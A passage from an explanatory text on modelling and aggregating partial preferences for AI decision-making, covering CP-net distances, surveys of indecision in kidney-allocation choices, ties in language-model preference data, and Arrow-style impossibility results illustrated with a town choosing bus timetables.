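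In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) report experiments in which following the ethical priorities didn't make decisions significantly worse, judged by the person's own preferences. In a set of slides, Rossi has also outlined a stricter design that merges the two CP-nets, gives priority to the moral order, and follows the person's preferences only where they are consistent with that order.

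### What the distance measures

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the distance by going through every pair of options. A pair adds:

- 0 if both orders rank it the same way, or if both leave it unranked
- 1 if the orders rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty *p*, at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one of them ranks it

They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one order ranks. A distance of 0 means the orders are identical, and 1 means one is the reverse of the other.

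Suppose the town has a charter under which wide, frequent and quiet are always better, all else equal, so its order is dominance. The resident with the bedroom window reverses the charter's order on one pair (C and F) and ranks three pairs that the charter leaves unranked (A and D, C and D, A and F). With *p* at 0.5, these differences total 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. There are 22 pairs that at least one of the two orders ranks, so the distance is 2.5/22, or about 0.11.

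Her neighbour worries that pedestrians won't hear quiet buses coming. If coverage is wide and the buses are quiet, he wants fewer of them, and otherwise he agrees with the charter. He reverses the charter on one pair, A and E, and ranks three pairs that it leaves unranked. His distance from the charter is also about 0.11, but he disagrees with it about which plan is best, while she disagrees only about which of two loud plans is less bad. A system with a threshold of 0.2 would act on both residents' preferences without further checks.

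The distance measures how much two orders disagree, but it weights every pair equally. A disagreement over two nearly identical timetables counts as much as one over a pair in which one plan leaves pensioners stranded, and pairs the town will never have to choose between count too. The distance also can't show which order is mistaken. It works best as a warning that someone should look at the specific disagreements.

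The distance also depends on which line of a table changes. If the council reversed the charter's line on coverage, the new charter would be 0.375 from the old one, more than three times as far as either resident is. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) note in *CPMETRIC* that a small change to a CP-net can produce a very different order.

Computing the exact distance between two CP-nets is slow, taking about 33 seconds with nine features. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* therefore offers two approximations that work directly from the tables and take about 27 milliseconds. When they were used to judge which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, one was wrong about 9% of the time and the other about 13%. *CPMETRIC* instead trains a neural network to estimate the distance. With seven features, its average error was about 0.025, compared with 0.037 for the better-suited approximation. Both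 papers tested their methods on randomly generated CP-nets, so the error rates for real people's preferences could be quite different. If a system overrides someone when the distance crosses a threshold, errors of this size could change the decision in cases near that threshold.

### When features interact

An "all else equal" statement is only useful if the preferred value of a feature depends on few other things, and moral rules often depend on many. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and analysed answers from 301 of them. They suggest that a customer who only wants tap water can usually go to the front, but one who wants a soda can't, even if both would delay the line equally. The statement "waiting is better than cutting in, all else equal" is therefore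 wrong in some cases.

To model judgments about cutting in line, Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets with variables for the scenario, such as the place and the reason for cutting, and for how people evaluate it, such as the length of the delay. The added variables make it possible to represent exceptions, but each yes-or-no variable that a preference depends on doubles the number of rows in its table, and someone has to think of the relevant features in advance.

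Other interactions have no natural direction. Suppose a resident doesn't care whether the buses are red or green, but wants the bus stops to match them. If her CP-net makes the preferred colour of the stops depend on the colour of the buses, it is inconsistent. It ranks red buses with red stops above red buses with green stops, which rank equal to green buses with green stops. Those rank above green buses with red stops, which rank equal to red buses with red stops, so the first combination ranks above itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two colours as a single feature, or allowing a loop.

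### Fairness across many decisions

Some concerns are about a series of choices rather than any single option. Suppose the town chooses a new timetable every year, and the council picks A over B ten years in a row. Each choice might be defensible, since the town doesn't rank A against B. But commuters are a third of the town and never get their first choice. If they should get it in about a third of the years, no individual plan can meet or violate that requirement. Similarly, a chatbot might give an acceptable answer to a contested question each time and still favour one side over thousands of conversations.

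Boutilier and colleagues set aside preferences over sequences of outcomes. One way to include them is to treat a whole ten-year programme as a single option, with a feature that counts the years in which commuters got their first choice. But with four plans to choose from each year, there are 4¹⁰ possible programmes, more than a million, and the council would have to plan a decade ahead.

Another way is to add a feature that records whether commuters lost out last year, and let the preference about frequency depend on it. That is enough for taking turns, but giving commuters their preference in a third of the years requires a running count. The council would have to keep that count itself, because it isn't part of any bus plan.

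## Do people hold incomplete preferences, and can surveys detect them?

A CP-net can leave two bus plans unranked, but that only helps if residents' preferences really are incomplete. Surveys can measure incompleteness only indirectly, through indecision (a refusal or inability to choose). A resident who won't choose between two plans might be torn, but she might also think they are equally good or not want to be responsible for the result. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney.

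### What forced choices leave out

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight patient profiles that differed in age, drinking and general health. Each person judged all 28 pairs and couldn't abstain. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that gives each profile a positive score *p*. In this model, the chance that someone chooses profile *i* over profile *j* is *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

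A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient. Perhaps six people in ten firmly prefer the younger patient and the rest firmly prefer the older one. Or perhaps nearly everyone is torn and leans slightly towards youth. A hospital might want to act differently in these two cases, but forced answers can't tell them apart. (Freedman and colleagues only used the scores to break ties between ways of matching donors to patients that gave the most transplants.)

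### Letting people flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about choosing between patients, who were described by age, drinking and number of child dependents. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 people in the other could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 275 times (30% of their answers).

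Analysts often either drop undecided answers or count each as half a vote for each side. The table compares the results of both methods with those of the forced group. The "majority patient" is whichever of the two patients got more votes on a question.

| Answers counted | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin group, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
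| Coin group, flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Dropping the coin-flip votes would reproduce the forced-choice result if undecided people, when made to choose, divided the same way as everyone else. Splitting those votes evenly would reproduce it if undecided people chose at random. Both assumptions failed, and the differences were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip votes would have to go to the majority patient to match the forced-choice group. So people who would rather flip a coin seem to lean one way, but less strongly than people who are willing to choose.

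The gap was widest on question 10, where 35 of the 62 people flipped a coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. The forced group split 54 to 6. The forced answers alone would suggest a near-consensus on a question that most people preferred not to answer when they could flip a coin instead. Still, the same patient came out ahead in both groups on all 15 questions.

A coin flip is also an ambiguous answer. McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two kidney patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to pick a patient, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. They can't have been torn between competing features, because only one feature differed. They may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, which is a view about fair procedure.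 Residents who ask the council to toss a coin between A and B might mean the same thing.

### Why people decline to choose

McElfresh and colleagues then ran a second study to try to work out why people flip the coin. They gave 132 people 40 comparisons each with the coin available, and gave another 132 people the same task without it. They fitted several models to each person's answers. Each model has a utility function, which scores patients by their features, and a threshold.

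The next table covers the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once. The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half.

| Model | The person flips when | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Large difference | the patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Low desirability | both scores are low | 8 |
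| High desirability | both scores are high | 22 |
| Conflict | neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted 30 of the others best, and simple baselines fitted the remaining six best. The network doesn't explain why people flip their answers, and for the typical person it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, chance could also have changed which model fitted best.

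The small-difference model is the usual assumption that people are undecided only when two options are nearly tied. It did better than the other simple models, but was the best fit for just over a quarter of people. The second most successful explanation was that people were undecided because both patients seemed to deserve the kidney.

The conflict model's failure is relevant to partial preferences because the model is essentially dominance applied to one person. It predicts a coin flip whenever each patient has some advantage, however small. Most people evidently trade features off against each other. They could still be unable to choose when there are weighty considerations on both sides, and this model wouldn't capture that.

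The experiments show that indecision doesn't always mean the options are nearly tied, but they don't show that anyone's preferences are incomplete. All of the models assume an underlying utility function, so a person who flips a coin between two deserving patients could still have a full ranking of patients and be unwilling to act on it.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that uses money to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Participants start with a sum of money and choose one or more items from a menu. If they choose every item, they receive one at random and keep all the money. If they choose only some, they later pick again from the same menu and lose part of the money if they take an item they had left out. An indifferent person loses nothing by choosing everything. A person who is torn cares which item she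 gets, so she has a reason not to leave it to chance, and she may pay to change her mind later. This is better evidence than a coin button, but it requires items that the experimenter can hand over, and a council can't give each resident her own bus plan.

### Asking the same question again

Another approach is to repeat a question and see whether the answer changes. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patient profiles.

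In the second study, people almost never changed their answers to the three easy questions. On the three controversial ones, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six questions. The changes didn't seem to come from rushing, since on one question people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

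Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in two sessions made the same prediction 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models of different sessions still made the same prediction only 88.6% of the time.

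Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

People may change their answers because they are torn between two options or because they only slightly prefer one. A resident with a complete ranking that puts A barely above B will sometimes choose B if her judgment varies a little from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were least stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar total scores, which fits either explanation. Consistent answers are also weak evidence of a complete ranking, because a torn resident might always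 choose the same way, for example by picking the plan with more coverage.

Answers that change with how the question is asked are harder to explain as random variation. A council could ask a resident to choose between A and B, or ask how frequent B's buses would have to be for B to be exactly as good as A. In 1988, Tversky and colleagues found that these two methods, called choice and matching tasks, give systematically different results. Cailloux and Destercke take this, along with similar effects from rewording the options, as evidence that people lack a clear preference between some pairs. The evidence is suggestive, but people could still have complete preferences that one of the tasks measures in a biased way.

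Unstable answers cause problems for AI systems, whatever the reason for the instability. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for people with both stable. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training. The researchers point out that some changes come from tiredness and others from reflection. A system should presumably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those caused by reflection, but it can't tell them apart from a list of choices alone.

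### Asking people to explain

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind people's answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people as they worked through three kidney allocation comparisons. Four changed an earlier opinion, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments.

One question compared a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life with a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve people chose the first patient, and one of them added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another participant, who chose the second patient, explained, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". A forced-choice survey would record both answers as ordinary votes.

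Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that a choice was difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs on two or more of the three comparisons. Hedging is weak evidence of indecision, and the interviewers had picked two of the comparisons because people found them difficult, so these figures don't show how common indecision is in general.

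Many participants in the interviews also said that giving each feature a weight was closest to how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. This may be one form of incomplete preference, since someone who knows only that coverage matters more to her than quiet can rank some pairs of bus plans but not others. Some people also used rules that no fixed set of weights can reproduce. For example, one participant cared whether a patient had dependents, but not whether the patient had one or two.

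### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si's model of a single person, which they call internal pluralism, allows for real conflict. A person has several priorities, each of which is a complete ranking with its own utility function and a weight for its importance. Call the total weighted evidence for each of two options *s*⁺ and *s*⁻. Two thresholds, *t* and *c*, then determine her state of mind:

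- She is indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is less than *t*, because nothing much is at stake.
- Otherwise, she is in conflict if the difference between *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ is less than *c* times their sum.
- In all other cases, she prefers the option with the larger total.

Suppose a resident cares only about coverage, with weight *w*, and frequency, with weight 1 − *w*. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the totals for A and B are *w* and 1 − *w*. With *c* at 0.25, she prefers A if *w* is at least 0.625, prefers B if *w* is at most 0.375, and is in conflict if *w* is between those values.

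Under this rule, when *t* is zero, she prefers A exactly when A would win even if each of her weights were up to 25% higher or lower. Her firm preferences are then transitive but incomplete, and they can match the pattern in the small-improvement argument. For example, with weights of 0.45 on coverage, 0.45 on frequency and 0.1 on quiet, she prefers A+ (A with quieter engines) to A, but is in conflict between B and either of them.

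This shows that the pattern is coherent and that a survey could look for it, but not that people's minds work this way. A sceptic could say that the person's weights imply a complete ranking and that the threshold only describes when she hesitates. Flanigan and Si use the weighted total to measure how well a system has learned someone's priorities, although they don't claim that the option with the highest total is the one the person most prefers.

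### Priorities that span many decisions

Some priorities apply to a whole set of decisions, such as requiring that commuters get their first choice in a third of the years. Flanigan and Si show that comparing one decision at a time can miss such priorities entirely.

Their example can be adapted to buses. Suppose the town will build one bus shelter this year and another next year, each in the north or the south. A resident puts 90% of the weight on each district getting a shelter and 10% on helping the north, where her family lives. The council asks where this year's shelter should go. On fairness alone, she would favour the north if next year's shelter is going south, and the south if it is going north. Since the council hasn't said where next year's will go, the two cases cancel out. That leaves only her concern for her family, so she says "north", and next year she says "north" again.

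A system that learns from these answers would put both shelters in the north. That placement scores 0.1 by her priorities, while one shelter in each district scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this on every question, no method can recover its weight from comparisons of single decisions, however many answers it has.

When the two cases don't cancel exactly, the answers can be misleading. If she wanted the north to get 60% of the benefit and the south 40%, she would lean north on each question, because leaving the north with nothing would be the larger shortfall. A system could wrongly infer that she wants the north to get everything.

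As a remedy, they propose asking people to state their priorities in words, translating those into utility functions, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They leave the details to future work. The translation could go wrong, but the resident could at least read the list and object if it left out fairness.

### What indecision is worth to a learner

Flanigan and Si also ran simulations to measure the harm done by forced choices and to test whether a system learns faster when people can report indecision. The simulated people chose among candidates with five features and gave each feature a fixed weight. The system asked the questions it estimated would be most informative.

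In the forced-choice simulations, people who were undecided either flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The system wrongly treated their answers as reflecting all of their priorities, with some random noise. Its estimates of how much weight they gave each priority were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
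|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the utility at stake. Forcing people to choose did little harm in a typical decision, because the system usually picked a good candidate even with the wrong weights. The risk is in the unusual decisions where the wrong weights matter most.

Reporting indecision made learning much faster. The next table shows results with both thresholds at 0.4. The largest possible error in the weights is 2.

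| Method | Average loss after 25 questions | Error in weights after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from reported indecision | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Force a choice | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Discard undecided answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |

The forced-choice row is a best case, in which people's answers always follow their overall leaning apart from random noise. The bus example shows why letting people report indecision helps. Ignoring noise, a resident who is forced to choose and picks A reveals only that her weight on coverage is at least 0.5. If she can report conflict and does, the council learns that her weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

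Letting people say whether they were indifferent or conflicted barely affected the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough for estimating weights. The distinction still matters when the council acts on the answers. If residents are indifferent between two plans, the council can pick the cheaper one, but if they are conflicted, the choice may deserve a public meeting.

The people in this study were simulated. They had exact weights and reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, and the system knew the general form of their preferences. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid thinking, and that the benefit could shrink if the system didn't choose its own questions. The idealised forced choices did better at the highest thresholds, when the simulated people were undecided about most pairs.

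### Preference data for language models

Developers often train language models on data from annotators who read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, often with no way to abstain. A Bradley–Terry model turns many such picks into a score for each answer. Suppose one answer is kinder and the other is more candid. If torn annotators pick at random, the scores come out close together, and developers can't tell that the annotators thought a lot was at stake. If torn annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the system learns to value length.

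Rao and Kupper (1967) allowed for ties by adding a parameter *θ* of at least 1, which makes the chance of preferring *i* to *j* equal to *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *θpⱼ*). The chance of a tie is the probability that remains after counting a preference in either direction. If *θ* is 2 and the scores are equal, each answer wins a third of comparisons and the other third are ties. If *θ* is still 2 but one score is four times the other, ties fall to 22%. Davidson published a similar model in 1970. Flanigan and Si report that Liu and colleagues applied such models to language-model training in 2024 and found that ignoring ties makes learning worse.

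These methods keep data that developers would otherwise distort or throw away, and they only require one more button. But they assume that ties are most likely when scores are close, which is the small-difference explanation that fitted only 29 of the 106 people in the kidney study. The model treats a tie between two excellent answers, or between a kind answer and a candid one, as evidence that the answers are about equally good, even if the annotator was torn and had no such view. Asking annotators why they couldn't decide would separate these cases from real near-ties, at least for annotators who know the reason.

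## Can partial rankings be combined fairly?

Even a perfect survey would leave the council with one ranking per resident. The council could combine them by majority vote on each pair of plans. This works for the four original bus plans, with A and B tied for first and C and D tied for last. But suppose the bus company withdraws those plans and offers three new ones.

| Plan | Coverage | Frequency | Quiet |
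|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Pensioners, who care only about coverage, rank the plans J, L, K. Commuters rank them K, J, L, and riverside residents rank them L, K, J. Two of the three groups prefer K to J, two prefer J to L, and two prefer L to K. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever plan the council adopts, two thirds of the town would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

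### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable aggregation rule might meet and asked which rules meet all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- **Any preferences:** the rule works for every combination of complete, transitive rankings that people might submit.
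- **A full ranking:** the collective ranking is always complete and transitive.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options. Majority voting fails the second, as J, K and L show.

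Eisermann proves that without the last condition, people form a queue in which the first person decides every pair she isn't indifferent about, the second decides the pairs the first leaves tied, and so on. If pensioners come first and commuters second, the four original plans rank A, C, B, D. The resident who puts coverage first and breaks ties by frequency ranks them the same way, but a town that used her method would ignore commuters whenever pensioners had a preference.

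### Letting the collective ranking have gaps

A council that works with partial preferences can drop completeness from the second condition and keep transitivity. The unanimity rule, which ranks one plan at least as high as another only when everyone does, then meets all the other conditions. It leaves J, K and L unranked against each other, so they don't form a cycle. No group is a dictator, because none can impose a comparison on its own, though each can prevent one. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) use this rule in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* to show that Arrow's result doesn't carry over directly to incomplete rankings.

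The relief from the impossibility comes from letting the town's ranking leave some pairs unranked. Pini and colleagues show that if the town's ranking must be complete, the impossibility holds even when residents can leave pairs unranked.

Endriss and Grandi's *Graph Aggregation* shows that the rules for combining preorders over three or more options into a collective preorder that meet three conditions are exactly the oligarchies. The first condition is that if everyone ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, the group does too. The second is that if nobody does, the group doesn't. The third is that whether the group does depends only on which people do. An oligarchy has a fixed set of members, and the group ranks *x* at least as high as *y* only when all of them do. Any member can therefore prevent the group from ranking *x* at least as high as *y*, and people outside the set have no influence.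 If everyone is a member, the oligarchy is the unanimity rule, and if there is only one member, it is a dictatorship.

The third condition is slightly stricter than Arrow's independence, because it ignores whether someone who ranks *x* at least as high as *y* prefers *x* or is indifferent. Eisermann uses Arrow's version and finds a larger family of rules. Except for a rule that always declares all options tied, these still have a core of people who decide a pair when they all have the same strict preference, and who can each block a comparison. But other people may have a say when members of the core are indifferent. In one of Eisermann's examples, adapted to the town, pensioners and commuters decide together. If commuters are indifferent, pensioners decide alone. Riverside residents have a say only if pensioners are indifferent, in which case they decide together with commuters.

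A council could hardly defend giving pensioners a veto and riverside residents a say only in whatever is left over. Eisermann proves that only two rules treat everyone alike and meet Arrow's other conditions. One is the unanimity rule, which gives everyone a veto, and the other ties everything.

### Where the vetoes come from

*Graph Aggregation* bases its proof on which sets of people can settle a comparison. A set is "winning" for a pair of options if the group ranks the first at least as high as the second whenever exactly the people in that set do. The conditions imply that the same sets are winning for every pair.

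Suppose any two of the three groups form a winning set, as under majority rule. Commuters and riverside residents put K above J, and pensioners and commuters put J above L. By transitivity, the town must put K above L. But only commuters prefer K to L, so commuters must be a winning set by themselves. By the same reasoning, for any two winning sets, the people who belong to both must also form a winning set.

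Pensioners and riverside residents together are also a winning set, and they share no members with the commuters. The overlap between the two sets, which is empty, would then have to win too, so the town would make comparisons that nobody supports. This rules out majority rule, and the argument repeats the steps of Condorcet's cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) builds on the same connection.

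If a rule meets the conditions, repeatedly taking overlaps of winning sets leads to a smallest winning set, because the number of people is finite. Every other winning set contains it. Its members can settle any pair by agreeing, and each of them can block because no set wins without her.

Completeness requires the rule to rank every pair, so this set can have only one member, Arrow's dictator. If two members disagreed about a pair, neither side would contain the whole set, and the rule would leave the pair unranked.

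### How quickly unanimity runs out

For the three groups, the unanimity rule leaves four of the six original pairs unranked, along with every pair among J, K and L. Real towns have more than three voters, and each additional voter makes unanimity less likely. If ten people each pick a side of a pair at random, the chance that they all agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

People rarely choose at random, so the next table also shows what happens when each person independently has a 90% or 99% chance of favouring the same plan.

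| People | Chance of agreement at 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | almost none | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost none | 0.004% |

Under a unanimity rule, a town of a thousand would almost never rank a pair, even if 99% of people would endorse the same comparison. The 54-to-6 split in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues would also leave a pair unranked.

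The table underestimates agreement on some pairs because people's opinions aren't independent. A is the same as C but quieter, so only an unusual resident would object to ranking A above C. But if even one resident likes to hear the bus coming and ranks C above A, the town no longer ranks A above C.

Eisermann points out that a person can block a comparison without disagreeing with anyone, by leaving the pair unranked. This makes the unanimity rule hard to use with a survey that lets people report indecision. If ten residents each left a pair unranked as often as people flipped a coin in the kidney survey (30% of the time), there would be a 97% chance that at least one blocked it. A council using the rule would need to know whether "can't decide" means "I object to ranking these" or "leave it to the others".

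### When the system has to choose

A ranking with gaps always has at least one maximal option if there are finitely many options. It may not have a top, meaning an option that ranks at least as high as every other. A and B are both maximal, but neither is a top because they are unranked against each other. A system that has to run one timetable and justify it by the town's ranking needs a top.

Requiring the collective ranking to always have a top or bottom option makes one person a dictator. Suppose two people have vetoes and their rankings are exact opposites. Every pair is then unranked, so there is no top or bottom option. The requirement therefore allows only one person to have a veto. *Graph Aggregation* proves this under its three conditions, and notes that much weaker demands have the same effect. It is enough to require that the group always rank at least one pair of different options.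 According to *Graph Aggregation*, Doyle and Wellman had already found in 1991 that dictatorship follows if the group must rank every pair that anyone ranks.

The original result by Pini and colleagues is weaker than later summaries make it sound. They prove that a rule with unanimity and independence, whose result always has a top or a bottom, must have a "weak dictator". If this person strictly prefers one option to another, the group never ranks the two the other way, though it may leave them unranked. This is not objectionable in itself, since everyone is a weak dictator under the unanimity rule. The conclusion in *Graph Aggregation* is objectionable, because there a single person's ranking becomes the town's.

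Pini and colleagues also ask whether it helps to pick a set of winners without ranking the rest. They assume that people's rankings have no ties, that an option wins alone if it is everyone's sole favourite, and that gaining support never makes a winner lose. Then there must be at least one person who always has one of her top options among the winners. The same holds if every option can be the sole winner and nobody can gain by misreporting her ranking. Again, the result is mild if everyone has this guarantee. A rule that picks all of the residents' favourites as winners gives it to everyone, but in the bus town that rule returns both A and B, and the system can run only one timetable.

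These theorems are about what can be guaranteed for every possible set of rankings, so a particular town may still avoid the problem. If it could afford plan E, with wide coverage and frequent, quiet buses, all three groups would rank E first. But a system that must act whatever people's rankings turn out to be can't rely on such agreement. Unless the council gives up one of the other conditions, it will need something besides the collective ranking, such as a coin toss or a rota, to choose between A and B.

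### Letting some people object

The council could accept a comparison as long as no more than a set share of residents object, but the accepted comparisons may then not be transitive. Suppose ten residents rank ten plans. The first ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten prefer plan 1 to plan 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to plan 10, which nine prefer to plan 1. A rule that ignores even a single objector would accept all of these comparisons, which form a cycle.

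A council might accept some loss of transitivity if it could still avoid cycles. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, study a condition proposed by the economist Kotaro Suzumura that rules out any cycle containing a strict preference. It still allows the group to rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* while leaving *x* and *z* unranked. They report an earlier result by Bossert and Suzumura for rules that meet this condition, respect unanimity, and treat all people alike and all options alike. The unanimity rule is still the only such rule if there are at least as many options as people, but other rules also qualify if there are fewer options.

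That helps a town of thousands choosing among four bus plans. It helps a chatbot less, because the possible answers to a question far outnumber the people who might have a view on them. Developers could draw up a shortlist first, but whoever chose it would have considerable power over the result.

Keeping completeness and weakening transitivity works no better. Amartya Sen studied a rule that counts every disagreement as a tie. In the bus town, A then ties with B and B ties with C, although A ranks above C. The ranking is complete, but anyone who prefers one plan to another can still stop the second from ranking above the first. A 1977 theorem by Blau and Deb, cited by Bossert and colleagues, shows that someone must have this power under a broad class of complete rules without cycles if there are at least as many options as people.

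### Restricting which preferences can occur

Majority cycles arise only with certain mixes of preferences. Suppose residents are deciding only how many buses to run per hour, and each resident has an ideal number and likes a plan less the further it is from that number. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when everyone's preferences have this form.

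When three plans are arranged in a line, single-peaked preferences never rank the middle one last. J, K and L are each some group's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. No ordering of the plans therefore makes all three rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) observes about Condorcet's cycle in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

Sen found a more general condition for strict rankings, which is that any three options include one that nobody puts first, one that nobody puts second, or one that nobody puts third. Pini and colleagues extend it to incomplete rankings by requiring it to hold however the gaps are filled in. Majority voting, with unranked answers counted against a comparison, then gives a transitive combined ranking with no weak dictator. But every gap in a resident's ranking adds ways to violate the condition, so this guarantee is most useful when people's rankings are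 similar and nearly complete. Pini and colleagues also find that majority voting works when people compare so few options that the combined ranking can't contain a chain of three, though such a ranking gives little guidance on which plan to run.

The council gives up the guarantee that its rule works for any preferences. It can check whether this year's survey meets the condition, but residents' preferences may change by next year. Restrictions are also least plausible when several features matter. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) quotes a survey of economic applications by Le Breton and Weymark, which concludes that restrictions solve the problem satisfactorily only when the options lie along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Bus plans with three features don't meet those conditions.

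### Asking how much people care

Rankings don't show whether plan K would leave pensioners stranded or only slightly inconvenienced. Arrow left such information out on purpose because he thought that, even if the strength of each person's preferences can be measured, there is no way to determine how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's.

Measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility. Brandl and Brandt describe a 1977 theorem by Kalai and Schmeidler that the impossibility still holds for utilities over uncertain prospects when there are at least four options. Different people's utilities have no common unit. Doubling all of a commuter's utilities describes the same preferences, but it would double her influence when everyone's utilities are added up.

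Weighted sums of utilities therefore require a way to compare one person's utility with another's. The council could ask residents to make these comparisons instead of making them itself. For example, it could ask whether they would rather be a pensioner under plan B or a commuter under plan A. Philosophers call such preferences "extended preferences". Residents will probably disagree in their extended preferences, and Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining them runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend looking for rules that violate independence.

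Giving points for each place in a ranking is a simple rule of that kind, with position as a rough measure of strength of preference. Suppose three residents rank three of the original plans A, B, D and two rank them B, D, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and D gets 2. If the bus company withdraws D, first place is worth one point and A beats B by 3 to 2, though nobody has changed her mind about A and B. The company could therefore decide the winner by adding or withdrawing a plan that nobody ranks first, and independence rules out that kind of influence.

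The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another solution, in which people grade options on a shared scale with terms such as "good" and "poor". This is less demanding than giving numerical utilities, but it works only if pensioners and commuters mean roughly the same thing by "good".

### Mixing the options

Brandl and Brandt avoid Arrow's impossibility result for decisions that can be divided, such as how to split time or money. They let the group choose mixtures of options and don't require its preferences to be transitive. Exactly one rule then treats everyone alike and meets suitable versions of Arrow's other conditions. The rule compares two mixtures using a random option from each and a random person. The group prefers the first mixture if that person is more likely to prefer the first option to the second than the second to the first. There is always at least one mixture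 to which the group prefers no other.

For J, K and L, the best mixture is a third of each, so the town would run each timetable for four months of the year. The shares needn't be equal. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates have cyclic preferences over four budget proposals, and the rule assigns two thirds to one proposal and a sixth to each of two others.

This suits a system that has to act, because it always produces an answer and has no dictator. But it relies on the strong assumption that each person compares mixtures by the same random-draw method, which takes into account which option she prefers but not how much. A pensioner who could put up with plan K for a week but not for four months doesn't fit the assumption, and neither does a commuter who would take any fixed timetable over one that keeps changing.

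## What if each person is described by a set of utility functions?

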